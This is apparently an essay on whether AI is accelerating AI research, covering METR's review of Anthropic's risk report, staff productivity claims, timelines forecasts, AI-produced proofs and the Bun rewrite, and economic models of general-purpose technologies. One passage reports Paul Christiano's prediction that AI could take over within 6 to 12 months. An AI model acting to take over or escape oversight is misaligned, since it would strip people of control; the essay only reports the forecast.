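A jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Anthropic's figures put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend. That gap doesn't show whether there was a jump, because a steady rise of 29 points a year from October would have put a model about 7 points above the old trend by April.

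METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster than before, and that compute growth therefore couldn't explain the acceleration. It had seen how much compute Anthropic used for each part of training, but Anthropic redacted the figures others would need to check this.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up of less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July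 models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

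### Why METR guessed 80 per cent

Most of METR's reasons for the 80 per cent are redacted. It thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the extra speed. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, Anthropic got most of its acceleration from AI that still worked under people's direction.

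The staff didn't all agree about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted another researcher's preferred explanation, which had nothing to do with AI.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, checks its plausibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The check starts from two sources of progress:

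growth in capability = growth from training compute + growth from better algorithms

Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as training compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

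Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a four- to ninefold rise. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months the gain has to be larger still. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold. That is like every researcher doing ten days of work in one day, a larger gain than a company could get by hiring ten times as many people.

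Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12-fold. That is close to the tenfold figure, but Cotra calls that figure very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The squaring also depends on experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses,

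software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and Anthropic also gives them 2.5 times the computing, progress is 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra computing, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as productive to achieve the same acceleration. On this reasoning, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration, only 55 per cent of the share METR attributed to it, and computing accounts for another 36 per cent of the acceleration.

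METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments could have grown faster while training compute stayed on trend. But Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments as far as it wanted at a constant cost. Chips are scarce, and those given to researchers can't serve customers. If Anthropic expanded its experiments less, AI's share would be closer to METR's figure. The answer affects how long the acceleration can last, since acceleration that depends on buying ever more chips isn't self-sustaining.

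### Forty-five times the code

The companies' own figures are much larger than METR's. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

| What someone measured | Result | How they judged it | What it can miss |
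|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | over 90% | count of code contributions | whether the code was worth writing |
| Code per Anthropic engineer | over 45 times the 2024 level | count of code contributions | quality, and work other than coding |
| Share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude | 26% | ratings by Anthropic's own models | mistakes the rating models share with Claude |
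| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding AI | up 100-fold in six months | computing use | what the computing achieved |
| Researchers' productivity at Anthropic | about 12-fold | informal reports by staff | people's poor sense of their own speed |
| Progress on AECI | 1.9 times the old pace | benchmark scores | work that is hard to specify or check |

Code is the easiest of these to count but probably the least informative about progress. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people write longer programs and ones they would once have skipped. Even if all of it were useful, coding is only part of research, and the other parts can limit the overall pace. Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code, but its models improve about twice as fast.

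The 26 per cent figure comes closer to measuring research, since it covers whole pieces of work. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic's models rated how much of it Claude had led. The trend is more useful than the level, because ratings that were always too high would still show a rise. Anthropic put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, a change too large to explain by ratings that were somewhat too high throughout. Some of the rise could have come from the ratings becoming more lenient over those months.

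The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding AI rose 100-fold, which means it doubled about every 27 days. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Epoch AI's Emberson, reports a similar rate for a slightly different measure, the value of researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. Dprkay read from an OpenAI graph that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of agents a day by mid-August. Six more monthly doublings would bring that to $480,000 a day, so this growth must slow soon, even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of its prices.

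Heavy spending on agents is some evidence that they are useful, since a company short of chips wouldn't keep using them to run useless agents. But it doesn't show how useful they are. As Naam pointed out, OpenAI's use of tokens has grown far faster than its number of experiments.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. A November 2026 follow-up with the same main title added an OpenAI version of the capabilities index.

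The best evidence would be a direct measure of research output, such as how much less computing Anthropic needs this year to train a model as good as last year's. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but couldn't publish them.

### What researchers think of their own speed

Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work have been unreliable. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it can't show how much AI helps today because the tools it tested are long out of date.

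Gains reported inside Anthropic have risen well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's later survey of technical workers. On LessWrong, *wunan's Shortform* quotes an early figure from one of the company's system cards (the documents that accompany its new models), in which heavy users of Claude reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of over threefold. One commenter did not believe it, citing METR's trial. By April 2026 the company's survey put the gain at about fourfold, and by November the informal figure was 12-fold.

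Exaggeration by staff could distort the rise from two to 12, because the surveys asked different people different questions and the answers weren't all inflated by the same proportion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The rise probably reflects a real increase, but these figures don't show whether AI now helps researchers four times as much as it did in 2025 or ten times.

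### A new pace or a rising one

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is consistent with both views. If the pace rose once and then stayed steady, AI is making thinking cheaper more quickly than before. The godlike view is right only if the pace keeps rising without a continual increase in people and chips.

Even a steady rise on the index would be very fast. If doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, as it does on the original index, a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold yearly increase in training compute, and 29 points to a nearly 90-fold increase. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in equivalent training compute, and growth faster than that would appear as an upward curve.

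METR's result also fits a self-improvement loop that is too weak to sustain itself. The loop strength of 0.56, which assumes that each index point adds 9 per cent to research effort, would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as with no loop, but no faster. METR's figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could be most of the way to a limit like that, or its progress could keep accelerating to much higher speeds.

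One more year of data should be enough to show whether the pace stays at 29 points a year or rises 1.9-fold again, to 55. That would take six more models if Anthropic finishes one every two months. METR's interval for the past year runs from about 22 to 42 points a year, so a year of data measures the pace to within about 10 points either way. Next year's estimate should fall between about 19 and 39 if the pace stays the same and between about 45 and 65 if it rises, and these ranges don't overlap.

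Three models wouldn't be enough, because a trend through three points over four months is about three times as uncertain as one through six points over ten months. If the pace rose more gently, by 30 per cent a year, it would take roughly 12 models over two years to distinguish the rise from a steady pace. These rough calculations assume that future scores will scatter around their trend about as much as recent ones have.

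They also assume that the index keeps working. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, and METR's own tests have similar problems, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Benchmark designers respond by writing harder tests, but dprkay suspects that an index may tend to produce straight lines whatever the models do if people keep adjusting its tests to the latest models.

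Even a clear upward bend wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic might also have bought chips faster. A better test would be a year in which Anthropic's staff and the computing power it used for experiments and training stayed roughly constant. If progress still sped up, the godlike view would have much stronger support.

### Forecasts after 5 November

The AI Futures Project didn't wait for more data. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said their forecasts had hardly changed. They had expected AI to accelerate progress much more gradually. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They calculated that reaching that speed by then would be about five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

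After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo the best human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's chart of automated research gave late 2027. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027.

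The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. The February date is especially fragile. It comes from a model in which the present situation was very unlikely, so few runs match it, and those that do tend to accelerate fastest. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

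Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with AI potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

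Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report and was puzzled that it had surprised them. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that the speed-up was at least 1.5-fold. Yet the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. For people who already believed the companies, METR's report mainly provided an outside check on the companies' claims.

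Sceptics mostly accepted that scores had risen faster but disputed the cause. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, had argued before METR's report that the capabilities index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI began to help researchers write code. Popst attributed the change to AI companies rapidly expanding new training methods that had started at a very small scale, and said such growth has to slow once those methods take up a large share of the budget. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is partly consistent with this, though METR thinks AI has since become the main cause.

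Dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently, which would mean the pace is still rising. But dprkay warns that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. One of the newer methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Dprkay thinks it may already use so much of the training budget that its share can't double again. If the expansion of reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration, progress should soon slow, even as AI takes on more of the research.

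## Whether AI only cheapens known work or does what nobody could do

Anthropic's models can gain 29 index points in a year while doing only work that people could already pay somebody to do. One way to test the view that AI will only make thinking cheaper is to ask whether people could have bought what AI produces before. If no amount of money had ever bought it, AI has done more than lower a price. The results of 2026 include clear examples of both lower prices and new abilities, and at least one result that is hard to classify.

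### A year of programming in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its 535,000 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would have needed a full year to translate the program. Claude did it in 11 days in May under his supervision.

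The computing would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, according to Willison (2026). If a small team means four engineers at $250,000 each, the team would have cost about six times as much.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the story is also an advertisement. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a public release. The backlog of code changes that Bun's AI bot had proposed had also nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. Bun (2026) released the Rust version on 20 August, about three and a half months after work began. That is still far less than a year, though Sumner's estimate for a human team may also leave out the time between finishing the code and releasing it.

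This is known work done faster. Anthropic had moved its own coding tool to the new version in June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed", which is what one wants from a translation. But even here, the speed led to a rewrite that would otherwise not have happened. Sumner thought a year with no visible improvements for users was unrealistic, and had planned to stay with Zig and impose stricter coding rules.

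### An extra day of warning

Hurricane forecasts are harder to classify. Agence France-Presse (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Weather agencies had already been forecasting further ahead for decades by using faster computers and more satellites. In that sense, AI delivered early an improvement that more spending would eventually have produced.

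But nobody could have bought the extra day of warning when last year's storms were approaching. If a town needs 60 hours to evacuate, a moderate improvement in accuracy that gives it a reliable forecast 72 hours ahead instead of 48 makes evacuation possible.

### Proofs that no budget had bought

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. OpenAI's agents proved that, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force can grow without limit in a finite time.

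The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

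OpenAI's agents built on a method that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. Their construction needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, but the prize required a smooth one. The agents removed that obstacle. OpenAI had started working on the problem after hearing rumours of related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. So people supplied much of the strategy, but nobody had obtained the result before.

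The other famous case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. OpenAI's system found a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

How much more slowly matters. For n variables, trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis allowed for cleverer methods, but said that each would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

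2^(O(n log log n ÷ √log n))

where O hides a constant. Set that constant to 1 and take logarithms to base 2. With 65,536 variables the exponent is then n, no better than trying everything. It falls to three-quarters of n at about 18 billion billion variables, and to half of n at about 10⁷⁷.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow therefore expects it to have no practical use. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. AI produced new knowledge here without making any known work cheaper.

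These two results aren't isolated. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) judged that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. In mathematics, at least, AI clearly does more than lower the price of work people could already buy.

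### When a lower price is a new ability

Someone who expects only cheaper thinking can reply that OpenAI bought a huge amount of it. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compares the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. If the proof cost $4 million, each of those years cost $1,000. Mathematicians paid $100,000 a year would have cost $400 million for the same 4,000 years, which a government could afford. No government tried, and it might have been impossible to hire enough of the few people who understand these equations. Still, the fact that nobody had bought this much thinking doesn't show that nobody could have.

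Weather forecasting shows why it is hard to separate making known work cheaper from doing something new. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather from equations. Working by hand, he spent about six weeks on a six-hour forecast for a small area, and got it badly wrong. He imagined 64,000 people doing arithmetic together to keep up with the weather of the whole globe. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated 24-hour forecasts in about 24 hours each. People had always been able to buy arithmetic, but a forecast that arrives after the weather is worthless. Once arithmetic became cheap and fast enough, people could produce something that hadn't existed before, a calculated forecast that arrived in time to be useful.

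The Navier–Stokes proof could be another case of this, with thinking in place of arithmetic. It would then still be true that AI makes thinking cheaper, but the "only" in that claim would lose most of its meaning. If a large enough fall in price can settle a 90-year-old question in four days, then saying that AI makes thinking cheaper sets no obvious limit on what it can do.

A better reason for doubt is that Richardson's problem needed little besides more arithmetic, so cheap arithmetic was enough to solve it. Cheap thinking will create new abilities only where more of the same thinking would be enough.

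### Answers that are quick to check

All of these successes came where somebody could find out quickly whether AI was right. Bun had a test suite with a million checks, which worked for either language because it was written in a third. Lean checked the proofs. Hurricane forecasters learn within days where the storm went, and have decades of past storms to practise on.

These successes are therefore mainly evidence of what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Narrow capabilities can still be important, since a better hurricane forecast can save many lives. Broad capabilities include running a school, where good and bad decisions can look alike for years. Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research needs only narrow capabilities, but godlike AI would need broad ones too.

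Whether AI's broad capabilities keep up with its algorithms depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to them. Suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient always makes AI 0.5 per cent better at broad tasks. A millionfold gain in efficiency would then make it a thousand times better at them. Suppose instead that the 0.5 per cent halves every time efficiency doubles. Broad capability would then never rise by more than about 65 per cent, even if the self-improvement loop ran for ever. Cunningham and colleagues think something like the second case is plausible, because a lack of data could hold back practical skills even after AI has surpassed people at improving algorithms. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and in the chemistry of new materials alongside slow progress in messier fields.

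AI researchers disagree about how likely this is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge describes a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark but is still held back by some gap between tests and reality. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because models already apply some of what they learn in training exercises to other tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, describes a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, who announce that general AI has arrived, but starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. Its weak spots, often poor judgement or an inability to check its own work, then limit what it can do. Schulman doesn't know how many more times this will happen.

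### How narrow progress could spread

One route is to build checks where none existed. For the Bun rewrite, Sumner had one copy of Claude write code and at least two others look for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They found bugs in code that looked plausible and compiled, including one that would have released the same piece of memory twice. A company could use the same method on a legal contract or a building plan. It would work less well there, because a reviewer with the same poor judgement as the writer will approve the same mistakes, and Sumner also had the million tests to catch what the reviewers missed.

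Cunningham and colleagues suggest a faster route from narrow progress to broad progress. An AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while people use it. Such a system could learn nursing or management on the job, as a new employee does, without needing a benchmark for either. None of the 2026 results described here is a discovery of that type, and the researchers also think it plausible that AI agents will be worse at such breakthroughs than at steady optimisation.

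### Ten thousand copies or one better mind

If cheap thinking can be a new ability, how far can a buyer get by running more copies of the same model? The estimate that one more ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour gives a rough exchange rate, if it compounds continuously:

equivalent number of copies = e^(γ × points), with γ between 0.15 and 0.3

| Lead of the better model | Copies needed at γ = 0.15 | Copies needed at γ = 0.3 |
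|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.5 | 20 |
| 20 points | 20 | 400 |
| 30 points | 90 | 8,100 |

Thirty points is about a year's progress at Anthropic's recent pace. If the best model's price stays the same while older performance gets 13 times cheaper, a buyer can have one copy of this year's best model or about 13 copies of last year's. According to the table, matching the newer model would take at least 90 copies of the older one, so the newer model is the better buy. This comparison can't support precise conclusions because it depends on an old estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues got by combining two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

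How many copies of a weak model it takes to match a stronger one depends on the task. If a weak model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a thousand independent copies have a 63 per cent chance of solving it, and 5,000 have a 99 per cent chance. If the weak model can't solve the problem at all, a billion copies can't either. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies helps less than this arithmetic suggests.

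Something also has to pick out the one right answer from 999 wrong ones. Lean can do that for a proof, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Substituting quantity for quality therefore works best for narrow capabilities, and a swarm that succeeds in mathematics may do much less elsewhere.

The Navier–Stokes effort used both many agents and a more capable model. Brown told Patel that many agents use computing less efficiently than one agent with everything in its own memory, but finish much sooner. At the same working speed, one agent would have needed up to a century to match 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. OpenAI also used an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Giving 10,000 copies of Astra the same problem would help to separate the two effects, but OpenAI's account describes no such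 run.

Fortnow believes that P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. If he is right, more copies of today's models won't be enough to solve it. But in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his own proofs, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

### The curve of capability

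*The Curve of Capability*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a general rule that each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of capability. The author once added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga computer and, some twenty years later, 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. Each upgrade doubled the machine's memory, and the two felt about equally useful. The author's other examples include programming and chess ratings, which Felten and Thorstad also cite. A programmer can do significantly more in two years than in one, but not in 366 days compared with 365. If the rule held for AI, exponential growth in computing would bring steady progress and no explosion.

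As with chess ratings, the result depends on the choice of scale. Measured by energy per kilogram, the atomic bomb looks like an enormous jump, since it releases about a million times as much as a chemical explosive. The post uses deaths instead, which puts Hiroshima in the same range as the firebombing of Tokyo. Anyone free to choose the scale can fit many histories to the curve.

A reader objected that the analogy with Moore's Law fails when algorithms improve. In 1977 cryptographers challenged the public to factor a 129-digit number called RSA-129. The reader recalled estimates that this would take hundreds of years even with Moore's Law, but new factoring methods made it possible by 1994.

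The 2026 cases give the curve mixed support. The Bun rewrite hardly tests it, because the aim was to reproduce an existing program. OpenAI's mathematical results fit it better. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and proved that their solutions can blow up with no outside force. The Navier–Stokes proof then took up to 176 times as many agent-hours, or about seven and a half more doublings, even though the agents already had the Euler result. But because a proof must be complete to count, steady gains in ability can produce nothing for 90 years and then a solution in a week.

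If a method for solving 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) steps for n variables, each doubling of computing lets it handle another 1/c variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no method could ever do better than a fixed gain per doubling. AI has now proved that one can, though in the example above a doubling still adds only about two variables when the formula already has 10⁷⁷. The reader who raised RSA-129 had thought a sudden takeoff most likely if an AI found a practical, fast way to solve problems of this type, but the new method is neither practical nor fast.

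The author acknowledges one great exception to the post's rule. Human brains are only about three times the size of our ancestors' brains five or six million years ago, yet humans went from occupying a small niche to dominating the planet. The author argues that apes were already superb at perception, movement and social reasoning and lacked only symbolic thought, which made those other abilities far more useful once humans gained it. The author thought this couldn't happen with AI, because researchers were working on every promising area and no key ability would lag far behind the rest.

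That prediction has held up poorly. AI can now settle a Millennium Prize problem but still can't learn an ordinary job the way a new employee does. The post said a sudden jump would require such lopsided abilities, and they arose without researchers neglecting anything. If what AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job, adding it could raise broad capabilities much faster than the curve allows. The post's other argument has held up better. Dolphins couldn't copy what apes had evolved, but engineers copy each other all the time, so even a sudden jump might not leave one company alone in the lead for long.

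## What general-purpose technologies do to an economy, and whether AI would differ

Even an AI that learns a skill overnight has to work in hospitals, factories and offices designed for people. Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly point to steam, electricity and computers. Each took decades to make workers much more productive, and none permanently raised the growth rate of the American economy. Those who expect AI to be different reply that no earlier technology could do nearly everything a worker does.

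### Steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam then added to annual growth in British output per worker. He counted both the growing stock of engines and railways per worker and the falling cost of the power and transport they supplied.

| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker |
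|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, mainly because steam power was inefficient and expensive for most of that time. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do what a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which textile mills couldn't use economically until the 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, one horsepower of steam power cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870. Until 1830, Britain got more of its power from water than from steam.

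Steam's slow start is weak evidence about AI because the price of AI has been falling by a factor of 13 each year. Crafts notes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law.

Electricity is a better comparison, because it worked well long before it made factories more productive. The Stanford economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

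A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through overhead shafts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained almost nothing. The gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor, as Buteau describes in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*. Without the shafts, the factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could place the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

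A company that gives its staff an AI assistant and changes nothing else is in much the same position as those early factory owners. It could adapt faster than they did, since reorganising an office rarely requires a new building and AI can help plan the change. But somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, and colleagues, customers and regulators have to accept that decision.

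### Computers and 2 per cent a year

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's essay was partly a reply to this puzzle. In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David answered sceptics who thought that the spread of computers had little in common with the spread of electricity.

Crafts suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers. On the estimates he uses, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Between 1996 and 2001 it added about 1.8 points a year.

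That surge didn't raise growth permanently. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Income per head rose about 20-fold over that time. Electric power, the car, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived, but none permanently changed the growth rate. Jones adds that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity hasn't risen in proportion.

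Jones is a Stanford economist whose essay appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in summer 2026. Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay had gone to proof, and he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June to work for the company.

Jones suggests that if new ideas in any field get harder to find, growth would have slowed without a succession of great inventions. The steady 2 per cent therefore need not mean that general-purpose technologies make little difference to growth. AI may be the next invention to keep growth going, in which case it would have a huge effect compared with a world without it, but the effect would not be visible in the growth rate. The steady doubling of Moore's Law was hard to interpret for the same reason.

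### A product that needs a hundred tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives the standard explanation for why such dramatic improvements would have so little effect on growth, which is that the economy has weak links, parts that improve slowly and hold back the rest. It builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services take up more of it.

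Suppose that making some product takes 100 tasks, each needing an hour of somebody's time, and that nobody can skip any of them. One unit then takes 100 hours. If machines do 50 of the tasks free and instantly, a unit takes 50 hours, so the same workers can make twice as many. If machines do 90 of the tasks, output rises tenfold, and if they do 99, a hundredfold. If s is the share of tasks that have become free,

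output multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Freeing the first 50 of the 100 tasks doubles output, and so does freeing one more when 98 are already free. Someone who looked at the economy after the first 50 would find automation rather disappointing, although half the tasks were already free. Both sides can use this example, because the effect of AI on output could stay modest for a long time, as those who expect cheaper thinking predict, and then become enormous over the last few tasks.

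Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of those tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as people are left with almost nothing to do. In the example, freeing 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by 2 per cent a year for ever. If machines instead free two of the original 100 tasks each year, growth starts at the same rate but speeds up, because two tasks are a growing share of those that remain.

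| Tasks already free | Next year's growth if 2% of the remaining tasks become free | Next year's growth if two more of the 100 become free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |
| 90 | 2% | 25% |
| 96 | 2% | 100% |
| 98 | 2% | unlimited |

The middle column looks like the last 150 years. It also shows how an economy could automate most of its work without growing any faster. AI would speed up growth only if it kept taking over tasks at the old rate or faster when few were left, and the remaining tasks are probably the ones that suit machines least.

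Weak links also explain why automating part of a job can make the person who does it more valuable. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, Jones recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Jones thinks Uber drivers will fare worse, since AI can take over their whole job.

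### When some tasks can partly replace others

In the example, nobody can make up for a missing task by doing more of another. Economists usually allow some substitution, which they measure with the elasticity introduced earlier for experiments and researchers. If σ is the elasticity between tasks, and everybody whose task isn't free carries on as before,

output multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

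where s is now the free tasks' share of spending. An elasticity of one half gives the same result as the hundred-task example. Other values give very different ones.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

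If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite as soon as any task became free. Computers do arithmetic almost for free, yet output hasn't become infinite, which is a good reason to think σ is below one. Estimating how far below is much harder.

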